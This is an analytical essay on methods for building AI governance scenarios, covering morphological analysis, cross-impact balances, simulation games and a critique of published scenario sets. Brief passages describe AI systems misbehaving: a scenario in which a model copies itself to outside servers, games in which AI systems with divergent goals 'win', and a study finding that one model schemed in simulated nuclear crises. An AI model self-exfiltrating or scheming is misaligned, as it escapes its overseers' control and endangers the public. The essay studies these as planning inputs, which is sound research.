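The exclusion of universal coordination with weak capacity is contestable. The Chemical Weapons Convention has lasted even though many of its members were slow to pass the laws it requires, and a promise about military AI may not need a domestic regulator. If the team changes this rating to "possible but doubtful", 24 combinations remain, including two that this rating alone had removed. In both, great powers cooperate but have little control over their own developers, with low rivalry in one and managed rivalry in the other.

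The case for ruling out universal coordination during open conflict is stronger but not conclusive. Countries at war rarely negotiate new agreements, but they sometimes keep old ones. Britain and Germany had both joined the 1925 ban on using poison gas, and neither used gas against the other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation may explain this better than the treaty.

To justify the merged axis, the team would have to rule out at least nine of the 27 pairs, and some of those exclusions would be hard to defend. For example, to remove the future with strong capacity, no coordination and open conflict, the team would have to make one of three false claims: that states cannot regulate firmly without common rules, that they cannot regulate firmly during a war, or that a war cannot happen when common rules are absent.

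Teams can still recreate the merged axis by accident. Ritchey observes that when two variables both run from low to high, exclusions tend to cluster where one is highest and the other lowest, leaving a diagonal band of matching values. If a team marks every odd-looking pair as impossible, that band will closely resemble the line from "strong and cooperative" to "weak and racing".

### The future that Norway's planners removed

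Norwegian defence planners used morphological analysis to prepare a 2007 review of the armed forces. Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* explains how a small group of experts described threats to Norway by their actor, goal, method and means. These variables had four, four, eight and six values, which gave 768 combinations and 176 pairs of values. The group kept only 12 combinations and sorted them into six classes, including strategic attack, coercive diplomacy and crime.

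One pair the group excluded was a state taking military control of all of Norway. The group found that only Russia might have a motive, and judged that Russia lacked the forces, given how long a build-up would take and how NATO could respond. Excluding this pair also removed every future in which a foreign power tries to overthrow the Norwegian government, because the group assumed that regime change required control of the whole country. A quarter of the 768 combinations had regime change as their goal, though other ratings would have excluded many of them anyway.

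Both judgments are about whether an attack would succeed, but defence planners also have to prepare for attacks that fail. In February 2022 Russia sent troops towards Kyiv, apparently to replace Ukraine's government, without enough forces to hold the whole country. Ukraine was not in NATO, so this is weak evidence about Russian plans for Norway. But it shows that a government may attempt something that careful analysts think it cannot achieve.

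Johansen recommends changing individual ratings to see how the results change, and the written record makes this easy. A critic can find a rating she disagrees with and trace which futures depend on it. In the governance case, a team convinced that China would never accept foreign inspectors might drop universal coordination, which would remove a third of the 27 combinations before any discussion of capacity or rivalry.

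### Scoring influences with cross-impact balances

In cross-consistency assessment, analysts judge only whether two values can occur together. In cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, they score how strongly each value promotes or hinders every other value. The scores can come from experts, stakeholders or published research, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the website of ZIRIUS, the German research centre where he developed the method.

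The table gives invented scores for a simple version in which each governance variable is either high or low. A positive score pushes a variable towards the value at the top of the column, and a negative score of the same size pushes it equally hard towards the opposite value.

| If this is true | Strong capacity | High coordination | High rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity is strong | – | +1 | 0 |
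| Capacity is weak | – | −1 | 0 |
| Coordination is high | +2 | – | −1 |
| Coordination is low | 0 | – | +1 |
| Rivalry is high | −1 | −2 | – |
| Rivalry is low | +1 | +2 | – |

To test a future, the team adds up the scores that each variable receives from the other two. The future is consistent if no variable's total pushes it away from its current value. In the "weak and racing" future, the totals are:

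- capacity: 0 − 1 = −1, which favours weak
- coordination: −1 − 2 = −3, which favours low
- rivalry: 0 + 1 = +1, which favours high.

All three totals match, so this future is consistent. If capacity is strong instead, with low coordination and high rivalry, its total is still −1. That puts it under pressure to weaken, so the future fails the test. With these scores, only two of the eight futures pass, and they are the two ends of the composite axis.

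The result depends heavily on how rivalry affects domestic capacity. The scores above apply if governments in a race relax their rules. If rivalry instead makes them tighten control, as the United States did with nuclear technology in 1946, high rivalry scores +1 for strong capacity and low rivalry scores −1. The "strong and cooperative" future still passes, but "weak and racing" fails, and a mixed future with strong regulators, no coordination and intense rivalry passes instead. If rivalry has no effect on capacity, all three futures pass.

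Rivalry probably weakens some rules and strengthens others, so a single score for its effect on "capacity" will be wrong about some of them. The team would do better to split capacity into security control and public-safety control, and score each.

This method can also cover much larger systems. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a model of ten global systems, each with three to five possible states. That gives at least 59,049 combinations, and software tests them all. The model's global governance variable has four possible values: minimal engagement, bloc consolidation, multilateral cooperation and thick global governance. These values separate allied blocs from wider agreements, and a coordination axis for AI should do the same.

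### A test of the IPCC's emissions scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, published a set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions that climate researchers used for years. The set had four storylines, based on whether the world favoured economic growth or the environment and whether it developed globally or regionally. Six modelling teams turned the storylines into 40 scenarios. The panel called them all equally valid and gave them no probabilities.

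Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied cross-impact balances to this set. They tested whether the assumptions within each storyline fitted together and whether the published scenarios had missed important kinds of future. They found that the storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set under-represented highly carbon-intensive futures.

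The IPCC had partly covered those futures, since one of its six groups of scenarios was explicitly fossil fuel intensive. But a researcher who gave each group equal attention would still have spent too little time on them, given that their assumptions were consistent with each other and they mattered greatly for policy.

This suggests that even a large, careful set of AI governance scenarios can be unbalanced if it is built from two broad axes. But the test's reliability depends on its scores. Experts with a different view of how economic growth affects energy use, for instance, might have found a different gap.

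### A survey-based model of AI

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied a variation of morphological analysis to AI. Their model has 14 dimensions, including how capable AI becomes, how quickly it improves and who develops it first. They report 47 values but define only 46. Comparing every pair of those 46 values from different dimensions would take 981 judgments.

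The researchers had respondents rate each value separately instead of asking experts to make those judgments. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. They then averaged the ratings of the two values in each pair, removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, and used an algorithm to group the remaining 1,120 pairs by similar scores, which produced four futures.

Averaging separate ratings cannot show whether two values fit together. Respondents gave an AI arms race a likelihood of 0.67, cooperation 0.37 and strong international governance 0.43. An arms race with strong international governance averages 0.55, while cooperation with strong international governance averages 0.40. This makes strong governance seem more likely to occur with an arms race than with cooperation, though no respondent was asked to consider an arms race and strong governance together. Kilian and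 colleagues also calculated how the ratings correlated, but two ratings can correlate because some respondents are more worried about everything.

The model separates some parts of governance that a composite axis merges. One dimension is international governance, which can be weak, moderate or strong. Another is "race dynamics", which can be cooperation, isolation, corporate monopoly or an arms race. A third covers safety standards among companies. As a result, one of the four futures, "Accelerating Change", combines competing blocs of nations with fairly good governance and safety standards.

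However, none of the 14 dimensions covers how well states regulate AI at home. The race dimension also lists corporate monopoly and an arms race as mutually exclusive, though they could easily happen together. And the definition of weak international governance includes conflict and race dynamics as possible causes, so anyone who rates it is partly rating rivalry, even though the two variables have separate names.

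### Conflicts among three variables

Three values can be compatible in pairs but impossible together. Suppose rival powers will accept universal AI rules only if each has strong inspectors who can prove that its developers comply, while friendly powers will accept partial inspection capacity. Partial capacity is then compatible with universal coordination if the powers are friendly, and with managed rivalry if there are no universal rules. Universal coordination is compatible with managed rivalry if capacity is strong. But all three can't hold together, because rivals would reject universal rules if capacity were only partial.

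The team can't remove only that combination by marking a single pair as incompatible. Ruling out partial capacity with universal coordination, for example, would also remove the viable version with low rivalry. It is better to judge each remaining combination as a whole, which is practical for 22 combinations but not for millions.

Cross-impact balances can detect some of these conflicts because they add up pressures from several variables. In the invented example, the combination of strong capacity, high coordination and high rivalry fails because rivalry discourages coordination more than capacity supports it. But each score still describes only one influence, so the scores cannot show that inspectors matter more when the powers distrust each other. The method also needs more judgments, because capacity's effect on rivalry may differ from rivalry's effect on capacity. With three values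 per variable, the governance case would need 54 scores instead of 27 ratings.

### Shared assumptions

Even careful experts will probably get some ratings wrong. If each of the 176 Norwegian ratings had a 99 percent chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that all were right would be only 17 percent. Many errors would not change the final list. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a group that underestimates Russia will do so in every pair where Russia matters.

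Adding respondents helps only if they think differently. Kilian and colleagues sought respondents from AI companies, universities, government and risk research, but also from AI safety forums and existential risk conferences, where people may share a view of how AI will develop. For governance, a team could ask diplomats and regulators to rate the pairs separately, then discuss only the ratings on which they differ. They might differ because the diplomats know of agreements that work without strong agencies, or because the regulators know of agencies that ignore agreements.

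### Consistency and probability

Surviving the test does not make a future likely. If a third of the surviving combinations contain open conflict, readers cannot infer the chance of war from that share. The share also depends on how the team divided its values. Splitting "open conflict" into cyberwar and conventional war would produce more futures with conflict without making conflict more likely.

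Some teams do consider probability when deciding which combinations to exclude. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) used morphological analysis to develop ten scenarios for Earth's next thousand years, to guide the search for technology on other planets. They removed combinations with unlikely qualities as well as impossible ones, but said they were not judging how likely the remaining ten were. Excluding unlikely combinations is reasonable when the aim is to widen astronomers' imagination, but it could be dangerous in emergency planning, where an unlikely event may be the main thing to prepare for.

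Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that cross-impact methods without probabilities are problematic for assessing risk, where analysts usually want to avoid underestimates. Suppose one future has a 2 percent chance and would cause losses of 500, and another has a 50 percent chance and would cause losses of 10. The first contributes 10 to the expected loss and the second contributes 5. A team that discarded the first as implausible would miss two-thirds of the expected loss.

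Cross-impact balances are also limited because they are designed to find futures in which no variable is under pressure to change. The world can spend years in a less stable state, as it did between Russia's suspension of New START and the treaty's expiry, so a planner should not discard a future only because it fails this test.

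## Simulations in which players decide the governance outcome

In a simulation game, people play governments and companies with their own goals, resources and moves, and their decisions determine how much regulation, coordination and rivalry there is at the end. Unlike in morphological analysis, nobody lists the possible futures in advance.

A game can also show how one variable changes another. A player whose country falls behind may abandon a treaty or take over a company, and the record of the game shows the order of events. Mathematical race models calculate what players with fixed goals should do, but people in a game can try moves that no modeller thought of.

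### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford developed Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to build advanced AI. CSER, one of the Cambridge research centres involved, describes it on its *Intelligence Rising* page as a training workshop for present and future decision-makers. Usually four teams play for four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Two teams represent governments and two represent technology companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version with eight roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent.

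Teams negotiate at the start of each turn. Each team then chooses up to two policy actions and assigns its AI researchers to projects, without knowing the others' choices. A policy action can be almost anything, such as regulating a company, proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and teams can keep it secret. Each team also has a budget and scores for "hard power", "soft power" and "cyber power", which it can spend to make an action more likely to succeed.

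AI advances along a technology tree, a chart of which inventions depend on which others. In the early version, a team rolled one die for each unit of research talent it assigned to a project. If a project needed at least one six, for example, three dice gave a 42 percent chance of success and six dice gave 67 percent. The later online version has two lines of research with several levels, and the most advanced level can transform society. New products create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce.

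A facilitator decides the results of the teams' actions. The rules leave many of these decisions to the facilitator's judgment, including the outcome of an attempt to nationalise a company and how safe an advanced AI system is. The online version also defines how each team can win and how everyone can lose together.

### What the designers learned from 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the game's designers ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences, with 20 to 60 participants each. The other 38 had between 4 and 20 participants, usually 8 to 12. These ranges suggest a total of roughly 400 to 750 participants.

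The designers found that players often reached international agreements, but these were not always robust. Aligning corporate and national interests was difficult, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development. In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for the consequences. Governments tended to act after problems appeared, and even their forward-looking policies were often too modest to keep up.

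These findings fit a future in which countries cooperate but have weak control over their own developers. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the rules partly explain why regulation was slow. The finding is still useful because governments in the game could have acted early and most did not.

The designers' conclusions are also based more on memory than on measurement. The three facilitators each wrote down their answers to three broad questions, then met to group the answers into themes. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. All three had helped create the game, and they regularly compared notes, so their impressions are not independent.

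### An agreement that failed at home

Players of one online game later published accounts of it. The American team spent several turns negotiating the Singapore Agreement. The United States promised to stop Alphabet from developing more capable AI, China promised the same for Tencent, and both agreed to share safety research. Nobody was assigned to check compliance, and companies outside the agreement kept advancing their AI.

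Meanwhile, China was secretly building up its cyber power. When China came close to winning, the American team told Alphabet that it would ignore research into cyber weapons. Alphabet went much further and openly began work on human-level AI. The Americans had already used both their actions for that turn, so they could not stop it. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, the United States responded with nuclear weapons, and a Chinese-led coalition eventually took control of the world.

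For several turns, this game combined high international coordination with weak domestic control and intense rivalry. The agreement then failed through both kinds of defection that Putnam describes. The United States chose to overlook one violation, then lost control of a company that committed a larger one. This loss of domestic control turned the rivalry into a war.

Some of this story came from the rules and the people playing. Unlike a player, a real government could respond to a crisis even if it had already made two decisions that year. The players could not all win together, which encouraged the American player to gamble. The person playing China had played before and asked for the role because he expected the others to be cooperative and easy to outmanoeuvre. The sequence of events is plausible, but one game cannot show how likely it is.

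### Two games with a worried superpower

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, runs another tabletop game. Players represent governments, AI companies and safety researchers, and one person plays the AI systems, whose goals may differ from those their developers intended. The nonprofit's best-known publication, the scenario *AI 2027*, drew on roughly 25 such exercises.

A participant compared two of these games. In the first, the US government was unusually competent and very worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried power, but it could not get a pause, and the AI systems won. The United States had far more computing power and did not share China's fears, so China had little to offer it. Even economic partners such as Brazil would not back the Chinese proposal because they feared opposing Washington.

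The second game is close to a mixed future in which one power takes safety seriously without a deal. China's government was competent, but coordination failed because China lacked bargaining power. A planner using a composite axis would expect better governance in China to make an agreement more likely.

The comparison is suggestive, but the two games differed in more than one way. The second began only about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which left China little time to act, and one organiser thought a bolder Chinese team might have done better. Both games also assumed that one government was competent, so they cannot show how a government becomes competent.

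### Games about a single government

Other exercises focus on decisions within one country. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) covers a series of games in which participants acted as the US National Security Council during an AI-enabled biological crisis. The exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible. Participants consistently preferred to build resilience through medical countermeasures, better threat detection and partnerships with companies.

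Domestic capacity in these games therefore meant something different from the ability to license or inspect developers. A government may be well prepared for the damage from a dangerous model but unable to prevent its release, so coders should record preparedness and prevention separately. The RAND games are also weak evidence about international coordination, because participants represented only one government.

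A game in Warsaw in September 2025 showed how rivalry can displace other domestic aims. Nineteen leaders of the animal welfare movement tried to protect animals in a world with very advanced AI, but great-power conflict and food shortages repeatedly overrode their efforts. Governments neglected animal welfare and cracked down on unrest, which hampered mass campaigns.

### Language models playing states

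Researchers have also had language models play state leaders. Models can play the same game many times, which lets researchers change one condition and keep everything else the same.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a game where players could cooperate or strike first. The researchers varied the number of powers, whether players knew when the game would end, and whether they could communicate. Having several powers instead of two raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. When players could communicate, they proposed informal rules and cited past cooperation, but some openly threatened to attack first.

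The models differed greatly in how often they went to war in the basic game, but the main effects appeared within each model. The direction of an effect is therefore more trustworthy than the predicted frequency of war. The result suggests that the number of powers can affect the risk of conflict separately from how hostile they are, and a rivalry axis that covers only the United States and China would leave this out.

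*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put models in charge of fictional states during nuclear crises. Claude managed escalation much as a skilled human leader might, GPT tended to be too optimistic, and Gemini was more inclined to scheme. Swapping models could therefore change the outcome even if the countries and rules stayed the same. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) reports that earlier crisis simulations gave mixed results on whether models escalate conflicts.

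*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with models playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland and Russia. It cautions that a result for "Denmark" describes how a model responds when told to act as Denmark, not how the Danish government would behave. The simulation was not completed at full scale.

These studies are about war and bargaining between states, so they provide little evidence about domestic AI rules. A more useful simulation for AI governance would give each state a legislature, a regulator and several companies with different goals. Running it a thousand times with one model would measure that model's behaviour precisely, but the results would not be equivalent to the decisions of a thousand leaders.

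### How far to trust the results

Some evidence suggests that role-play improves forecasts. Avin and colleagues cite research in which both experts and novices predicted conflicts badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups who acted out the roles and interacted with each other were much more accurate. But researchers could check those predictions against what had happened, which nobody can yet do for a game about AI in 2035.

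The results also depend on who plays. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included participants with expert knowledge of AI or its governance. Expertise makes their decisions better informed, but people who study AI risks may seek safety agreements more readily than politicians would. All five conference games were at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. About half of all the games were in Britain.

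Facilitators have a particularly strong influence on domestic capacity. If a facilitator believes that governments can easily take over AI companies, takeover attempts will tend to succeed, and the game will produce strong states. Treaties depend more on the players, because two teams have to agree before the facilitator decides what follows. A planner should therefore give more weight to a finding about capacity if it recurs with facilitators who hold different views.

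The small number of games is a further problem. Suppose researchers start half their games with strong regulators and half with weak ones, to see whether strong regulators make an agreement more likely. With 20 games in each group, they could reliably detect a rise from 30 to 73 percent in the share of games that produce an agreement. To detect a rise from 30 to 50 percent, they would need about 93 games in each group. That total is more than four times the number of games the designers of Intelligence Rising ran in nearly four years.

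### Coding games on separate variables

The closing summary of a game may contain little about governance. The summary of one early game in Cambridge, for example, opens with 17.1 percent unemployment, a basic income and Chinese plans for a small city on Mars. To compare games, researchers need to code each one, recording the same variables in the same way.

The people who run a simulation should define the codes before play begins. Domestic capacity could count as strong if a government can make its leading developers stop a project, coordination as high if the rival powers have common rules and obey them, and rivalry as high if either power is trying to weaken the other. Two people who did not run the game should then code its record independently. If they agree on 85 percent of the codes and would have agreed on 50 percent by chance, their agreement is 70 percent of the way from chance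 to perfect agreement.

An invented set of 40 games shows how to compare the results with a composite axis.

| Domestic capacity | Coordination | Rivalry | Games | On the composite axis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | High | Low | 6 | Yes |
| Weak | Low | High | 14 | Yes |
| Strong | Low | High | 7 | No |
| Weak | High | High | 6 | No |
| Strong | High | High | 3 | No |
| Weak | High | Low | 2 | No |
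| Strong | Low | Low | 1 | No |
| Weak | Low | Low | 1 | No |

Half of these games end in a mixed future, which a single axis would miss. The share would be about 71 percent if the three variables were unrelated and each was high as often as in the table, so the variables tend to be high or low together. With only 40 games, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent, and the range would be wider if the same few facilitators ran all the games.

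Coders should record every turn as well as the final outcome. The Singapore Agreement game spent several turns in a mixed future but ended with one power in control. By then rivalry was low and everyone followed the same rules, so a careless coder might place the game at the "strong and cooperative" end of the axis. Coders should therefore also record whether states agreed to the common rules or a victor imposed them.

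Existing games could provide much of this information with little extra work. Intelligence Rising facilitators already use a form to rate themes such as agreements, military threats and espionage. If they also recorded the three governance variables each turn, the results would show which usually changes first.

Planners can combine games with fixed scenarios by starting a game in one of the mixed futures from a scenario set, then seeing whether that future lasts or testing a proposed law in it. Organisations are beginning to use games for this kind of testing. At SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and the charity that manages Intelligence Rising presented Science 2030, a game for stress-testing the next five years of AI in science.

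If players reach a combination that a morphological analysis ruled out, the team should recheck the pairwise rating that excluded it. But a combination that never appears in a game may still be possible. A combination with a 5 percent chance of occurring in each game has a 13 percent chance of not appearing in any of 40 games.

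## How published AI scenario sets divide governance

Published scenario sets contain only the futures their writers chose, unlike games, in which players can reach a mixed future that nobody planned. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains five scenarios that the office prepared quickly for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The office published a new set in June 2026. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five stories with two endings each, and the OECD used a two-by-two matrix in 2024.

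Two other sets come from researchers who worry about catastrophic risks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports on a workshop that a Canadian think tank and the Canadian government held in Ottawa in March 2025.

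| Scenario set | Domestic regulation | International coordination | Great-power rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | British policy stays fixed, and other countries have no axis | Shares an axis with rivalry | Shares an axis with coordination |
| UK, 2026 | British policy stays fixed, and other countries have no axis | Shares an axis with rivalry and supply chains | Shares an axis with coordination and supply chains |
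| CFG, 2025 | No parameter, but appears in the stories | Separate parameter | Separate parameter |
| OECD, 2024 | Part of one "global governance system" | Part of the same system | A theme in each scenario, with no axis |
| MIRI, 2025 | Differs between scenarios, with no axis | Differs between scenarios, with no axis | Differs between scenarios, with no axis |
| Canada, 2025 | A policy response, not a variable | A policy response, not a variable | No axis, though the number of leading developers partly reflects it |

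None of the six sets gives domestic regulation its own axis. The 14-variable model by Kilian and colleagues left it out too.

### The UK's cooperation axis

For the 2023 set, the UK team consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team discarded combinations whose outcomes did not fit together, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

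None of those five scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, and only "AI Disappoints", which had the least capable AI, scored 3. The team left out largely favourable futures so that every scenario would challenge policymakers. As a result, officials could not use the set to test a policy in a world with very capable AI and even moderate cooperation.

The UK's 2026 set has six axes and includes a scenario with a cooperation score of 5. At the bottom of the cooperation axis, rivalry over AI leads to conflict and disrupts supply chains. At the top, countries agree on shared standards and supply chains are fairly stable, but they still compete strategically and use AI for military purposes.

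The Government Office for Science explains that its extremes are the plausible limits for 2030, not the best and worst outcomes imaginable. This is reasonable over such a short period, but it means no scenario has low rivalry. Universal support for safety standards appears only as an example of an unexpected shock that officials might use to test their plans.

The table breaks down what each of the 2026 scenarios describes under cooperation.

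| Scenario | Score | Common rules | Rivalry and conflict | Trade and supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | None mentioned | Frequent state cyberattacks, but strong defences prevent serious escalation | Governments use more trade controls |
| Open Frontier | 2 | Western rules have little effect on leading Chinese AI | American and Chinese spheres of influence, with conflict in East Asia | Conflict and export controls limit computing power |
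| Augmented Growth | 5 | Allies share safety standards, and countries only partly follow wider ones | Rivalry continues | None mentioned |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | None mentioned | No arms race mentioned | Countries like Britain depend on foreign AI, and access can depend on political alignment |
| Take-Off | 1 | Rival AI alliances multiply | An arms race as tense as the Cold War | Export controls reshape supply chains |

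Transformation Economy and Take-Off have the same score but would require different policies. A hotline between Washington and Beijing could prevent a war in Take-Off, but it would do little about Britain's dependence on two American companies in Transformation Economy. Slow Burn scores higher than both, apparently because strong defences keep cyberattacks from escalating, since it mentions no shared standards. Even the score of 5 for Augmented Growth mainly reflects agreement among allies. (A written description of its chart puts the score at about 4.)

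### Whether to split cooperation too

The 2023 set treated job losses as part of how widely people used AI. After peer review, the 2026 team gave labour displacement its own axis to avoid conflating it with usage. Widespread use can destroy jobs, but it can also make workers more productive.

The scores for adoption and displacement still tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.73 across the five 2026 scenarios. This reflects the writers' choices and is not evidence about the real economy. Only separate axes can represent Augmented Growth, which scores 4 for adoption but 2 for displacement because companies use AI widely but keep people involved in most tasks.

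How far governments agree on AI standards is separate from how hostile they are to each other, just as how much companies use AI is separate from how many people they dismiss. The office also suggests in its notes that the relationship can change direction. More capable AI could cause an arms race or encourage countries to cooperate, and unsafe AI could also bring them together. A frightening incident might therefore increase both rivalry and coordination, which a single score cannot show.

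Two axes would probably be enough, one for shared standards and one for conflict and supply chains. The case for combining conflict and supply is stronger because a war in East Asia would probably disrupt the supply of chips. With two extremes per axis, moving to two governance axes would increase the number of pairs to check from 60 to 84. The team could still publish five scenarios, so this would add work for analysts but not for readers.

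A broad label can also change meaning when other officials use it. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the 2026 scenarios and reinterpreted "global cooperation" as whether Britain builds or buys its AI and how much the country influences international standards. That is sensible for a health department, but if the Ministry of Defence used the same label for the risk of war, both departments could report that a policy survives "low cooperation" even though they had tested it against different problems.

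### How CFG separates rivalry from agreement

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) narrowed a list of 25 parameters to nine, which include rivalry and agreement as separate items. CFG counts rivalry as escalating if the American and Chinese governments have both launched major projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI. These could be investments of more than $10 billion, nationalisation or far-reaching partnerships with companies. An agreement counts if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, adopt binding limits on developing AI models above a certain threshold.

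CFG's stated rules don't prevent rivals from reaching an agreement, but the definition of an agreement excludes treaties among allies and pacts between only the United States and China.

In CFG's scenario "Unstable Pause", an AI model copies itself to outside servers, and two governments then agree not to let their companies release more capable models. They also ban open-source models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, but both continue to develop AI in private. CFG's yes-or-no parameter has the same value for this scenario as for one with no agreement.

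The definition of rivalry also includes some domestic control. A government that nationalised its AI companies would meet one of the criteria for rivalry, even though nationalisation could give it the power to enforce safety rules.

Expert feedback also led CFG to separate an AI arms race from acute conflict. Its first draft assumed that an arms race would lead to such conflict, but experts suggested that countries might instead settle into a long, cautious rivalry. CFG then wrote a second ending, "Multipolar World", which combines intense rivalry with coordination. In it, China blockades Taiwan and the two powers come close to nuclear war. They then agree to pause some military AI, and outside auditors monitor their data centres.

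National regulation was not among the nine parameters, although two of the discarded candidates came close to covering it. One was the 2024 US presidential election, which CFG considered important mainly because it would affect export controls, open models and rivalry with China. The other was a developer crossing a danger threshold in its own safety policy without the required safeguards. CFG judged that this would mostly affect which developers stayed ahead and whether countries signed a treaty.

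But regulation strongly influences the stories. "The Agent Economy" and "Silicon Blackmail" are two endings to the same story, and they diverge partly because American law reaches further in the second. In "The Agent Economy", the United States bans the open release of powerful models, while the EU requires publicly funded models to be open. In "Silicon Blackmail", an American order also claims authority over cloud providers abroad. The EU responds with stricter enforcement against American companies, which then suspend their services in Europe.

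Readers may not notice these choices at first, because CFG presents the five stories by how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates. Two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, so at least two of the stories must differ in some other way. Readers have to open the stories to find out which ones contain a treaty.

### What CFG's exclusions remove

CFG lists four kinds of combination that it excluded. Applied exactly as written, these rules would leave 210 of the 512 possible combinations.

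The rule with the greatest effect on governance excludes escalating rivalry in any world where AI has not greatly accelerated AI research, which removes a quarter of all combinations. CFG argues that governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority without that acceleration. But governments may start a race because they expect a breakthrough. In CFG's own arms race story, both governments launch their national projects in 2026, before AI takes over much of the research. The UK's Open Frontier scenario also combines slow progress with hostile spheres of influence, so the British team considered a similar future plausible.

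Another rule excludes scenarios that combine a "narrow" American lead over China with a clear front-runner (a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors), unless there is a multilateral agreement. This rule depends on what "narrow" means. CFG defines it as less than one year in its list of parameters, but describes a lead of at least one year when explaining the exclusion.

Suppose an American company is 18 months ahead of everyone else and there is no agreement. The American lead is not narrow under the first definition, so this future stays in the set, but it is narrow under the second, so the rule removes this future. The difference matters because this future is close to MIRI's "US National Project", in which Washington tries to turn a lead into control over global AI development.

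The first definition matches the word "narrow" and is probably the one CFG intended, but it also applies when China is ahead. If a Chinese company led by 18 months, the best American developer would be behind, and therefore less than a year ahead of China. The rule would then remove a future in which China clearly leads and no treaty exists, which Western governments would probably want to prepare for.

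CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models are available but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considers these futures plausible but less relevant to policy. But they are essential for officials considering a ban on open models, because they are where a ban would sacrifice the most benefit for the least protection. Leaving them out makes the ban look better than it should. The printed code for this rule also seems to be reversed, because it excludes open models when safeguards fail, not when they work.

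### Scenarios built on goals, strategies and responses

The OECD chose "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access" as its two axes. In its ideal scenario the global governance system achieves both, in the worst it achieves neither, and in the other two it favours one at the expense of the other. These axes describe what governance achieves, not who governs. AI could be equally safe under strong national regulators, international inspectors or unusually careful companies, so a planner could use this matrix to see that safety matters but not to decide which institution to build.

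Barnett and Scher organise their scenarios around broad strategies. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In "US National Project", the American government races to develop advanced AI, while in "Light-Touch" it mostly leaves companies alone. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow each other's progress by threatening to attack AI projects.

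| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are judgments by people who openly favour a halt. Still, the table gives a plausible reason to separate domestic control from other kinds of governance. Moving from Light-Touch to a national project greatly reduces misuse, because fewer people have access to powerful models, but it increases the risks of war and of lock-in, such as a permanent authoritarian regime.

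Threat of Sabotage would be hard to place on a composite axis. The countries are hostile and need little formal cooperation, as at the "weak and racing" end, but AI develops slowly. AI projects must also be secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival governments to see their progress and sabotage it.

For the Canadian workshop, Cass-Beggs and da Mota used three variables: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. The five scenarios range from almost no further progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. Regulation and international cooperation appear only in a list of possible responses.

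Labels like "Light-Touch" and the workshop's "Hypercompetition" can hide large differences, as can the threat types in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Hypercompetition means that two or more developers have a superintelligence they can control, but the developers could be two companies in one well-regulated country or the armed forces of two enemies. Writers who do not want governance axes can reduce this problem by stating the level of domestic regulation, coordination and rivalry in each scenario.

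### Policy levers and outside uncertainties

The best reason to leave domestic regulation out of a scenario is that the scenario's user controls it and wants to test it. Both UK sets omit new British policy for this reason, although the 2023 report says it is implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030.

This reason does not apply to other countries' laws. British officials can't decide whether the United States will require its developers to let outside experts test their models, but a British policy may depend on it. Suppose a new testing centre in London would be worth 10 if American law gave it access to the models and 2 if it had to rely on volunteers. If the chance of such a law is *p*, the centre's expected value is:

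10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 8*p* + 2

If spending the same money on cyber defence would be worth 5, the government should build the centre only when *p* is above 37.5 percent. A scenario set that varies American regulation would show officials that their choice depends on that regulation.

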